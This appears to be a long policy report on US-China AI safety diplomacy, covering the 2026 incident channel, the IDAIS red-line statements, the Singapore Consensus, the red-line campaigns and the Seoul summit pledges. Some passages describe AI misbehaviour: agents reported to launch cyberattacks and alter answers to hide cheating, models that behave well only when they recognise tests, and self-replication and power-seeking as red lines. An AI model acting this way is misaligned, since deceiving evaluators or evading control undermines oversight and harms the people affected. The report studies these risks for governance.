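| Incident channel, September | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" | Which incidents count, who staffs the channel, what follows an alert |
| Model testing, November | Bessent expects an exchange of methods for testing before release | No mention in Xinhua's reports of the September and November summits | Which models and risks, which agencies, how much detail |
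| Military decisions, November | People must take part in "major military actions" | Xi says AI must always remain under human control | What is "major", what taking part means, whether a text exists |

The incident channel is the firmest of these, since both governments announced it in almost the same words. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent escapes a test and breaks into an American hospital's computers. American officials might mistake this for an attack by the Chinese state. A prompt warning from the Chinese government could prevent that mistake, if the Americans believed it. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds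 Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the governments had still not said who would answer.

Bessent described the military understanding in two ways during the same interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that it should not be autonomous in "major" ones. The first version would prevent a drone from attacking a tank without a person's involvement, but the second probably would not, because attacking one tank is hardly a major military action. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against the safety risks of AI and for keeping it under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. The Chinese may regard the general phrase about human control as covering military decisions, or Bessent may have described a conversation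 as an agreement. American diplomats in Geneva were opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons that week, so Washington probably sees the understanding as political.

Both governments had also said they would hold another meeting of the new dialogue by the end of November. Xinhua's report on Shenzhen and AsiaOne's report on Bessent's interview describe only the leaders' discussions and mention no separate session of experts. Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

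### Looking for promising topics

Researchers had already tried to identify useful topics for such a dialogue. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, technical standards, company white papers and the papers that companies publish with new models. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side says at home.

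Readers of both languages went through the documents line by line and labeled 430 passages by the risk they described and the remedy they proposed. Two authors separately judged how much the countries agreed on each subject, then settled any differences between their judgments by discussion. They called the overlap strong if nearly all the material agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of it diverged.

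| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies and experts |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; unexplained decisions; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Testing models; simulated attacks; outside audits; licensing or registration; labels on AI-made content |
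| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

The strongest agreement was on ordinary product quality, which standards bodies could handle without a summit. Agreement on dangerous capabilities was mixed. Both countries' documents mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but the two governments could agree to "test for chemical risks" and still run quite different tests. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for information on hazardous chemicals as a kind of forbidden content, under the same heading as gambling and pornography. American policy focused more on how much a model would help someone build a weapon, compared with what that person could find on the internet.

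Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that governments discuss testing for dangerous capabilities and keeping powerful models from non-state actors. They wanted technical standards bodies to address reliability, and unofficial groups to discuss newer ideas such as rules that apply above a certain amount of computing power.

The study has two main weaknesses. It did not measure how consistently different readers coded the same passage, and 161 of the 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many from Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump cancelled in January 2025. The study discusses that cancellation and warns that the topics countries agree on may not be the ones most worth discussing.

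Kimmel addressed the last point with a small poll, using some of the study's topics. Seven former American officials with experience of Chinese negotiations and six people from unofficial AI talks or AI safety work rated twelve topics for importance and for the chance of progress. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials thought progress more likely than not only on nuclear risk and on using AI to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The unofficial participants were more hopeful about almost everything. When Kimmel combined importance with feasibility, chemical, biological and nuclear threats ranked near the top, along with non-state actors.

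Thirteen people drawn from one diplomat's contacts and their referrals cannot represent a profession, and the poll had no Chinese panel of former officials. The difference between the groups is still plausible, because former negotiators have watched agreements fail, while people who attend successful dialogues may expect governments to behave as reasonably as their colleagues did.

### Did the ideas travel?

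The statement on nuclear weapons is the oldest official step that can be tested for whether ideas passed from unofficial to official talks. Participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had discussed human control of military AI from its early years, and Fu and Allen both had contacts in government. But the United States, Britain and France publicly committed in 2022 to keeping people in control of nuclear launch decisions, and in May 2024 an American official urged China and Russia to do the same. The American government therefore did not need scholars to suggest the policy. If the dialogue made a difference, it was probably by familiarizing the Chinese side with the idea before the American request.

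Unofficial proposals for the incident channel are better documented. On 12 May 2026, the day before Trump reached Beijing, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, recommended "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents". Xiao, who is also Edelman's counterpart in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. Two days later, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed incident reporting and early warning. Both published their suggestions four months before the governments agreed to the channel.

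No one is known to have taken the proposal to an official. According to the Asia Society, China's foreign ministry relies heavily on outside experts, including some at Tsinghua, so the proposal could have reached officials in Beijing through them. But it was the American delegation that proposed the alert system, and Bessent made it his priority in the talks before the summit. The Asia Society found that American officials had not seriously engaged with China's AI safety experts. The Americans could easily have thought of a hotline themselves, since Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963. AI agents had also broken into other companies' systems that summer, which gave both governments a new reason to want one.

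Model testing also appeared in unofficial work. Siddiqui and colleagues recommended it to governments in 2025, and Xiao and Cai both proposed exchanges on evaluation in May 2026. Bessent's wording in November is close to theirs, but the idea might have come from existing American policy. In June, the US government had set up a voluntary process under which companies could give the government up to 30 days to test a model before release.

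In May, Bessent announced the goal of keeping advanced models from non-state actors, which matches another of the 2025 recommendations. The match probably reflects a shared interest, since neither government wants terrorists to have such models. The evidence is weakest for the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions. Sun had suggested extending the nuclear statement to more countries and adding detail, but he did not propose a general rule for conventional operations in the essays that Concordia AI's newsletter summarised. The United States had required human judgment over the use of force since 2012, and governments had been debating autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014.

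Better evidence of whether governments use the results of Track 2 talks may never appear. Edelman values these talks because they let people explore where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability". Officials have little time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies, so they can take what they want from outsiders' work and ignore the rest. Deniability also makes it difficult to check whether they used any of it. A government that wants to present an agreement as its own achievement will not publish the memo it came from, and the memo's writers may keep quiet to be invited again.

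### Mistrust

Hass and Edelman argue that their dialogue lasted because both countries feared what AI could do to them, and that official talks can work on the same basis. They do not claim that the dialogue created trust between the governments. They compare the situation with the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over weapons while expecting the worst of each other. Edelman was also impressed that Chinese participants said AI was moving faster than their government could manage.

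Kimmel's history of earlier agreements is less encouraging. China suspended several military and law-enforcement dialogues in 2022 after then US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on the two militaries' crisis line, but the Chinese did not take the call. A 2015 agreement against cyber theft of trade secrets soon broke down because it depended on judging a government's intentions.

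The unanswered call matters most for the incident channel. A country whose AI system has caused damage may not want to admit it before it knows the facts, and a country that receives a warning may suspect a cover story. Exchanging warnings about minor incidents every month would help, because officials would know one another and have some record of whether the warnings were accurate before a serious incident occurred.

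Some American critics think Beijing benefits from talking without agreeing, because long negotiations may discourage Washington from adopting new restrictions while Chinese companies catch up. Kimmel grants that either government might want talks for appearances, or to delay binding rules. He also worries that Xi's call for "secure and controllable" AI may refer partly to protecting China's technology from foreigners. But he does not think these concerns rule out cooperation on threats that would hurt both countries. His argument is strongest for terrorism, where each government gains if the other keeps terrorists from getting a dangerous model. It is weaker for military AI, where each fears that the other will ignore any rule and gain an advantage.

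China has its own reasons for suspicion. Cai wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules for assessing risk that the United States had defined alone. Chinese state media have accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a blockade. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists several American actions before the May summit, including a memo in which White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI. In September Kratsios supported the new dialogue but said it must not "drift toward global governance". A Chinese response in The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) was warmer.

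### Chips for safety

One possible package deal would trade American chips for Chinese safety commitments. China wants access to the advanced chips used to train large models, and the United States wants China to test its models and keep the most dangerous ones secure.

Trading chips for safety commitments is difficult because a chip works for years after delivery, whereas a government can abandon a promise to test models the next day, perhaps without anyone noticing. Suppose withholding a shipment of chips is worth 5 units to Washington, and a Chinese safety commitment would be worth 8 if Beijing kept it. The trade makes sense for Washington only if it thinks Beijing is more than 62.5 per cent likely to keep its word (5 divided by 8). Few people in Washington are that confident, so such a deal would need some way to check compliance.

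Beijing has similar doubts about Washington. American controls on chips began in 2020, and the Biden administration expanded them four times. The Commerce Department tightened them again on 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, to cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, Nvidia's H200, had attracted few Chinese orders because China was trying to build its own. If so, permission to buy more H200s would do little to persuade Beijing, which would ask for something better.

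Kimmel would keep export controls in the economic talks and out of the safety dialogue, so that a dispute over chips cannot stop a warning about an accident. The governments have made this separation harder by holding the first AI session inside the trade consultations, where the same senior officials bargain over tariffs. That gives the AI talks access to decision-makers, but it also tempts either side to hold up an exchange on model testing until it gets what it wants on trade.

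### Who staffs the talks

The Asia Society calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who know how to test advanced models usually lack the authority to order action on the results, and those who have the authority cannot run the tests.

On the American side, the most experienced testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI voluntarily let CAISI evaluate their models, but it cannot stop a release. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director four days after he started because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing evaluations. The National Security Agency has both technical skill and influence, but the Chinese would be unlikely to welcome an intelligence agency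 as their first partner. Bessent can speak to Trump directly, but his small staff has little background in AI.

China has no single equivalent of CAISI. In February 2025 several universities and laboratories formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country in discussions with foreign safety institutes. The association is a network and does not test models itself, although some members do. The United States has put one of these members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on a trade blacklist. China's foreign ministry can negotiate principles, but it cannot give orders to the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the security services or the army.

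These gaps affect each of the 2026 agreements differently. Experts from CAISI and the Chinese laboratories could compare testing methods without much political authority, provided their governments let them meet. The military understanding needs defence officials on both sides, and a treasury secretary cannot interpret it for them. The incident channel needs both experts and officials at short notice, because whoever answers a warning about a runaway AI agent must find someone who can judge whether the technical account is credible, and then reach someone with the power to hold back a retaliation.

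Nuclear and radiological risks may be the easiest topic for bringing the two kinds of people together. Since April 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads, has tested Anthropic's models for knowledge that could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The tests take place in a top-secret setting, so the agency could not show Chinese visitors the questions, but it could discuss how to design such a test. China's AI safety framework also lists the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a concern. The Asia Society expects that building a system to connect expert exchanges with political oversight will take at least one or two years.

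## Statements on AI risk agreed by scientists from rival countries

Chinese and Western scientists have held five International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) since 2023, and the participants signed a joint statement at each one. The talks resemble Pugwash, except that Pugwash mostly passed its findings to officials in private. IDAIS participants publish their statements and names, so anyone can look for their wording in later documents. A UN agency and several campaigners have cited the statements, but there is no clear case of a government turning a limit proposed in them into law.

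### Five meetings and their texts

The first dialogue took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Four computer scientists convened it: Yoshua Bengio; Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who has also won the Turing Award; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists nineteen signatories. The Safe AI Forum, which began as a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, has hosted the later dialogues with partners.

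Most participants are academics, but IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* also lists staff of ByteDance, Zhipu AI and Anthropic. Fu Ying, who led the Chinese side of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, signed three of the first four statements. A few signatories worked for public bodies. One in Venice was a senior manager at Singapore's media and technology regulator, and two in Shanghai came from a research institute under China's industry ministry. The dialogues are therefore mostly Track 2, with a small element of Track 1.5.

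The scientists draft their statements quickly. In Beijing they discussed risks and regulation and agreed on a text on the first day, according to the organisers' *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, and the organisers report that the officials were enthusiastic. In Venice the scientists presented their text to a group of policymakers and the former Irish president Mary Robinson, who also signed it. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes three days of drafting and signing in London. The organisers' accounts do not mention who writes the first draft or whether anyone has refused to sign. A participant who dislikes a sentence can leave without signing and the others can still publish, whereas a diplomat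 in the weapons talks could stop the whole text.

| Meeting | What the statement added |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Registration of the most capable models, outside audits, and shutdown of any system that crosses a "red line" |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines, with the burden of proof on developers |
| Venice, September 2024 | Warning thresholds below the red lines, emergency plans, research on verification |
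| Shanghai, July 2025 | Evidence that existing systems can undermine human control; red lines that outsiders can verify; systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | Measures against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, including testing thresholds with legal force |

Some demands became more practical over time. At Ditchley the scientists wanted governments to be able to shut down every copy of a dangerous system. That is possible when a model runs only on its developer's computers, but not once thousands of people have downloaded it. In London they asked developers to test models before making them available for download, and to delay the release if necessary. Other demands became vaguer. At Ditchley and Beijing the scientists wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Venice they proposed international funds for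 safety research, which should grow to a "significant fraction" of world spending on AI research.

The statement from the London meeting dealt with criminals and terrorists who use AI, whereas earlier statements had concentrated on AI that escapes human control. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the text in Chinese and English. The signatories predicted that within a year, people with very few resources would gain some cyberattack capabilities previously limited to states, and they asked the United States and China in particular to coordinate against the threat. A month later, Scott Bessent gave the official US-China talks a similar aim, though both governments already had their own reasons to want it.

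### How to tell that a red line has been crossed

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the five limits agreed in Beijing. Each limit would need a measurement and depends on a word the scientists left undefined.

| No AI system should | What someone would have to measure | Undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | Whether an agent can get a working copy of itself running elsewhere; how much of the work on its successor people still do | "Assistance" |
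| Act to increase its power and influence unduly | Whether it acquires money, access or permissions that its task does not require | "Unduly" |
| Substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | How much better people do with the model than with the internet alone | "Substantially" |
| Be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm | What it achieves against a realistic copy of a network, and what that attack would cost in reality | "Serious" |
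| Be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other lines | Whether it behaves the same way in tests and in use | "Consistently" |

The limits on copying, cyberattacks and deception apply to what a system can do, so a regulator could find a violation in a laboratory before any harm occurred. The limit on seeking power applies to what a system does, so a regulator might not discover a violation until afterwards.

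Even a well-designed experiment may not settle the matter. Suppose testers give two groups of 40 novices a harmless task that requires the same skills as making a weapon. Four people (10 per cent) succeed with the internet alone, and eight (20 per cent) succeed with the model. In groups this small, the model's true effect on the success rate could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 25. The testers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of 10 points, and someone would still have to decide whether that difference is "substantial".

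In their London statement, the scientists reported that AI gave people "substantial virology uplift" in writing laboratory protocols, compared with using the internet alone. Writing a protocol is different from designing a weapon, and the signatories did not mention red lines, so they left open whether AI had crossed one.

Deception is the hardest to measure. If a model behaves honestly in 300 randomly chosen tests, a statistician can say with 95 per cent confidence that it deceives people in less than 1 per cent of such situations, assuming it behaves the same way outside the tests. But a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would also pass all 300, and the International AI Safety Report found that models increasingly recognise tests.

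Recent incidents show the same gaps in the definitions. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered on 23 September 2026, reports that AI agents had launched coordinated cyberattacks on their own and altered answers to hide their cheating. The attacks would cross the Beijing line if the losses were serious. The deception would cross it if the agents could mislead people consistently, but people caught them in these cases. No institution has the authority to decide either point.

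IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the Venice text, tried to solve part of this problem by proposing early-warning thresholds that show when a model is approaching a red line. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing. Above them, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the system is safe, and governments could require independent experts to approve it before training continued. The thresholds would help with copying, because an agent that completes most of the necessary steps gives some warning before it completes them all. They would help less with deception, since a model may hide how close it is to the threshold.

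### The Singapore Consensus

Better tests require research, and in April 2025 a larger group of about a hundred people met in Singapore to try to agree on what that research should be. They included researchers from leading American companies and Chinese universities. Bengio, Russell and Zhang helped write the resulting Singapore Consensus, which sorts safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems in use. A second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), has sections on assessing the risk of losing control of AI and on secure facilities for testing models.

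The Singapore text prohibits nothing. A company can support more research on deception without withdrawing a product, and a government can fund it without slowing its own AI industry, which probably makes such an agenda easier for competitors to accept. But if the research produced a reliable test for deception and a leading model failed it, the Singapore text would not oblige the developer to do anything. The Beijing statement would require the developer to stop, but it provides no test.

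### The campaign for red lines

In September 2025, campaigners at the UN General Assembly launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The organisers were the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), the think tank The Future Society, and Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* reported more than 200 signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but predicted that they would struggle to turn words into action. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had co-hosted the Beijing dialogue, also supported the Call, according to CoinGeek.

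The Call did not specify the limits. The organisers of a later workshop in Athens tried to, and The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) lists seven areas, including several of the Beijing subjects as well as manipulation, children's safety, autonomous weapons and human rights, among others. The paper's detailed red lines "do not represent full consensus". A wider group raised more concerns but agreed on them less firmly. By early December 2026, governments had not concluded the agreement requested in the Call.

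On 21 September 2026, heads of state and government took up some of these concerns in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that they wanted mandatory testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution. Three days later, campaigners responded with CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build a better one, which then does the same. The campaigners asked governments to limit it until developers can do it safely. They objected that companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits, and wanted a common threshold that independent experts verify.

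Others made similar appeals that month. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, repeated a request from the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, to limit AI self-improvement. Brakel also wanted governments to invest in hardware that could verify compliance with a future deal between the United States and China. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reported a warning from Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion".

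By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed the September statement on self-improvement. FAR.AI signed, but none of the Chinese institutions from the scientists' dialogues did, so the statement is weaker evidence of agreement between rivals than the Beijing text.

The September statement also sets a different limit from the one in Beijing. Suppose AI agents cut a year of a company's research to four months, while managers approve each step and engineers help. The Beijing limit would allow this, and so would the *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), which opposes only fully automated self-improvement that people cannot monitor or halt. Under the September statement, the company would have to stay below a threshold that outsiders had checked, even if its own managers approved. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI,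 Nuclear Arms Races* dates the Rome text to 16 July, so campaigners had at least three versions of this limit in circulation by the autumn.

### Who has adopted the wording

In Venice the scientists referred to their Beijing red lines. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Concordia AI recommended the five lines as a source of ideas for an international agreement. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, cites both the Ditchley and Beijing statements in footnotes. The campaigners behind the September 2026 statement cite the Global Call. These references show that people read the statements, but they do not bind anyone.

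Zhang claimed much more in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, published by FAR.AI, saying that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference for their policies and regulations. He is in a position to know, but he is also one of the conveners, and he does not name any regulation in the quoted remark.

A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest to adoption. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* describes the framework, which the two organisations wrote together and released in July 2025. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research, all of which correspond to limits in the Beijing statement. The framework has no separate heading for power-seeking, but it adds manipulation and collusion. The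 laboratory then tested 18 leading models against these limits, which goes further than anything in the IDAIS statements.

The personal connections are also strong. Concordia AI had promoted the Beijing lines in Seoul, and two of the laboratory's researchers signed the Venice statement. But the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had proposed both red lines and "yellow" warning lines in July 2024, two months before that statement. The dialogue may therefore have taken the idea of warning thresholds from the laboratory, or both may have taken it from safety policies that Western companies had already published.

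The call by heads of state is a weaker example of the scientists' influence. The scientists had been asking for mandatory audits and incident reporting since 2023, but so had many others, and the incidents of summer 2026 gave governments an obvious reason to want both.

### Advice to organisers

On 31 October 2023, the day the Ditchley statement appeared, Guest and two colleagues published their advice on running AI dialogues. One of the three, Fynn Heide, signed that statement and now heads the Safe AI Forum, so their paper also helps show how the organisers think.

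They recommend that participants investigate questions together and avoid bargaining. Inviting people from third countries makes a meeting feel less like a contest between the United States and China. Inviting the same people again strengthens relationships, while inviting new people widens the network, and the right balance varies. Organisers should also make sure participants know how far each other's influence extends. A professor may sincerely support a limit that a company in the same country then ignores, and foreign colleagues should not take this as a betrayal.

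Guest and colleagues describe three ways a dialogue could do harm. First, talking about powerful AI may make participants more eager to build it, so facilitators should keep the discussion to safety and perhaps avoid military uses. Second, meeting foreigners may damage the careers or credibility of people who care about safety, or lead officials to think they are interfering in foreign policy. Organisers can respond by pointing to earlier cooperation between rivals. Finally, participants may spread knowledge of how to build stronger systems.

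### Are the signatories chosen because they agree?

To a large extent, the participants are chosen from people who are already likely to agree. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to choose people who will engage constructively, for example because they want to improve AI safety. Of the 32 people who signed in Shanghai, 21 had signed at least one earlier statement. Four of the 31 signatories in Venice worked for the Safe AI Forum itself. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and dismisses fears that AI will take over, is not on any of the first four lists of signatories. Silicon UK reported that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who signed in Beijing, was struck by how much the participants agreed, but this was partly because of who was invited.

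The organisers reply that a dialogue does not have to represent the whole field. Guest and colleagues want participants to agree on actions that their own institutions could take, and to show that experts in both countries are worried. A small, friendly group can do that. Eleven of the Shanghai signatories were also new, including a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Stepfun and an adviser to xAI. The statements are good evidence that prominent people in both countries will publicly support the same limits, but poor evidence of how many researchers agree, so a government should not treat them like the UN panel's findings.

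The undefined words in the red lines also suggest that the agreement was shallower than the list of names implies. Futurism's *Loss of human control or malicious use of these AI systems* criticized the Venice text as vague about the exact dangers. If even people who share the same fears settle for "unduly" and "substantially", governments that distrust each other will find it harder to agree on numerical limits.

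### Could the talks spread dangerous knowledge?

Guest and colleagues give three reasons to take this risk seriously. Employers who fear leaks to a rival may forbid their staff to attend. New ideas could speed up the most advanced developers and leave less time for safety work. The ideas could also reach more developers, so more of them would have to agree on any limit and it would be more likely that one acts recklessly. Besides the rule against sharing technical specifics, the paper recommends choosing participants who will obey it and keeping the discussion conceptual.

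These precautions suit the existing meetings fairly well. The published statements contain nothing that would help an engineer build a stronger AI model, and in London the scientists asked that research on biological defences avoid producing new means of attack. Outsiders cannot check what people from competing companies told each other in private, but rivals can already learn a good deal from published research.

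The precautions make it harder for the scientists to act on their own proposals. Conceptual discussion was enough to write the five red lines, but not to establish how a particular model behaves near one of them. For that, testers from two countries would need to compare methods in detail, and a good test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon can contain dangerous information. In Venice the scientists proposed research on verification methods that protect secrets, so that a state could check a developer's test results without seeing the model. Until such methods work, the organisers can either keep their discussions general and safe, or help governments test models against a red line and accept some risk of leaks.

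## The AI summits and the pledges made by companies

The scientists in the dialogues could only call on AI developers to stop before their systems crossed a red line. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen developers promised to do so. It was the second of four AI summits, at which both governments and companies have made public commitments. None of these commitments is a treaty, and ten of the sixteen companies had not kept every part of their promise by the February 2025 deadline.

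### Four summits by invitation

The summits have no founding treaty, fixed membership or permanent staff. The host government chooses the guests, sets the agenda and circulates a declaration, which each country decides whether to sign. No single government can therefore block the text the way Russia could in the weapons talks. But a declaration on advanced AI means little unless the countries that develop the technology sign it, so the host has good reason to accommodate the United States and China.

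| Summit | Host's aim | Countries, without the EU | Signed the main text | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Agree on the dangers of the most capable AI | 28 | 28 | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Get firm commitments on safety; add innovation and inclusion | About 28 | 27 (ministers' statement) | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Attract investment; discuss jobs, culture and public benefit | About 90 invited | About 60 | United States, Britain |
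| New Delhi, February 2026 | Spread the benefits of AI, especially to developing countries | More than 100 | 86 | No major AI power |

The Bletchley Declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) explains that only some of the countries attended the second day, where their leaders agreed on a separate statement about testing models before release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes this smaller group as focused on American allies. The testing agreement started slowly. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 report that three of four major developers had not yet given Britain's new AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to.

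People outside government helped to prepare the Bletchley meeting. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023), then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, writes that Carnegie had argued for testing before release, a safety institute and an international panel of experts. All three were among the meeting's results. Carnegie's apparent influence is uncertain, because the claim comes from Carnegie itself and because Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced in June 2023 that three leading companies would give his government early access to their models.

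South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed by video link to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024), and ministers from a larger group of countries issued a statement the next day. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign the statement, and its reasons are unclear.

France then widened the agenda. Safety became part of "Trust", one of five strands, according to GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*. President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to promote €109 billion of planned private investment in AI. Cuéllar, who attended all four summits, told a Carnegie Endowment podcast that Europeans in particular had tired of being seen only as regulators. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the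 industry, and the United States refused to sign the final statement. Britain also refused, saying the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

The New Delhi summit was more like a trade fair. Fathom's *The Biggest AI Summit Yet* reports more than 250,000 registered attendees, while *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports 600,000 participants. The latter also describes complaints that companies had captured the event and that civil society groups could not get into the rooms. American officials promoted exports of American AI, and the Chinese delegation promoted open-source models and multilateral governance, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. Michael Kratsios told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, but his government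 still signed the declaration.

### More signatures, fewer specifics

In Seoul, ministers promised to work out shared thresholds for severe AI risks. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes this as the first such agreement between countries. The ministers' statement gave examples of severe risks, including a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making chemical or biological weapons, and one that could copy itself without human permission. They planned to develop the proposals before the Paris summit.

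The Paris statement contains no thresholds. Its signatories wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and they only "note" the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits. Because they did not specify how safe a model must be, a government could not use the Paris wording to decide whether to stop a release, though it could test a model against the Seoul examples, at least roughly.

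Hosts have an incentive to write this way as the guest list grows. Suppose each country has a 2 per cent chance of objecting to a particular sentence, independently of the others. The sentence has a 57 per cent chance of meeting no objection with 28 countries, and a 13 per cent chance with 100. A host who wants every country to sign will end up removing most sentences that would require anyone to act.

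The signature counts alone do not prove that vaguer commitments attract more countries, because France and India also invited more of them. About two thirds of the countries invited to Paris signed, a lower share than at Bletchley. Vague wording can also deter countries from signing, since one of Britain's stated objections to the Paris text was that it was not practical enough. Still, both countries that had refused to sign in Paris signed the New Delhi declaration, which relied on voluntary initiatives throughout. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) points out that the declaration has no way to hold governments to its principles.

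### What the companies promised in Seoul

The sixteen companies included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, China's Zhipu, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* records their agreement with the two host governments. Each company pledged to publish a "safety framework focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025.

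AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the eight promises behind that framework. Most of them left a good deal to the company:

| Promise | Room for discretion |
|---|---|
| Assess the risks of a model before release, and before and during training | During training only "as appropriate" |
| Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable | Each company chooses its own |
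| Explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds | No required methods |
| Not develop or deploy a model "at all" if it cannot keep risks below them | The company judges whether it can |
| Keep improving these methods | No measure of progress |
| Assign roles and resources to the work | No minimum |
| Report publicly on all this | It may withhold sensitive commercial information |
| Explain how outsiders are involved in assessing risks | "If at all" |

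Another clause let companies change their approach to any of these points if they explained the change publicly. The governments appointed no one to check compliance.

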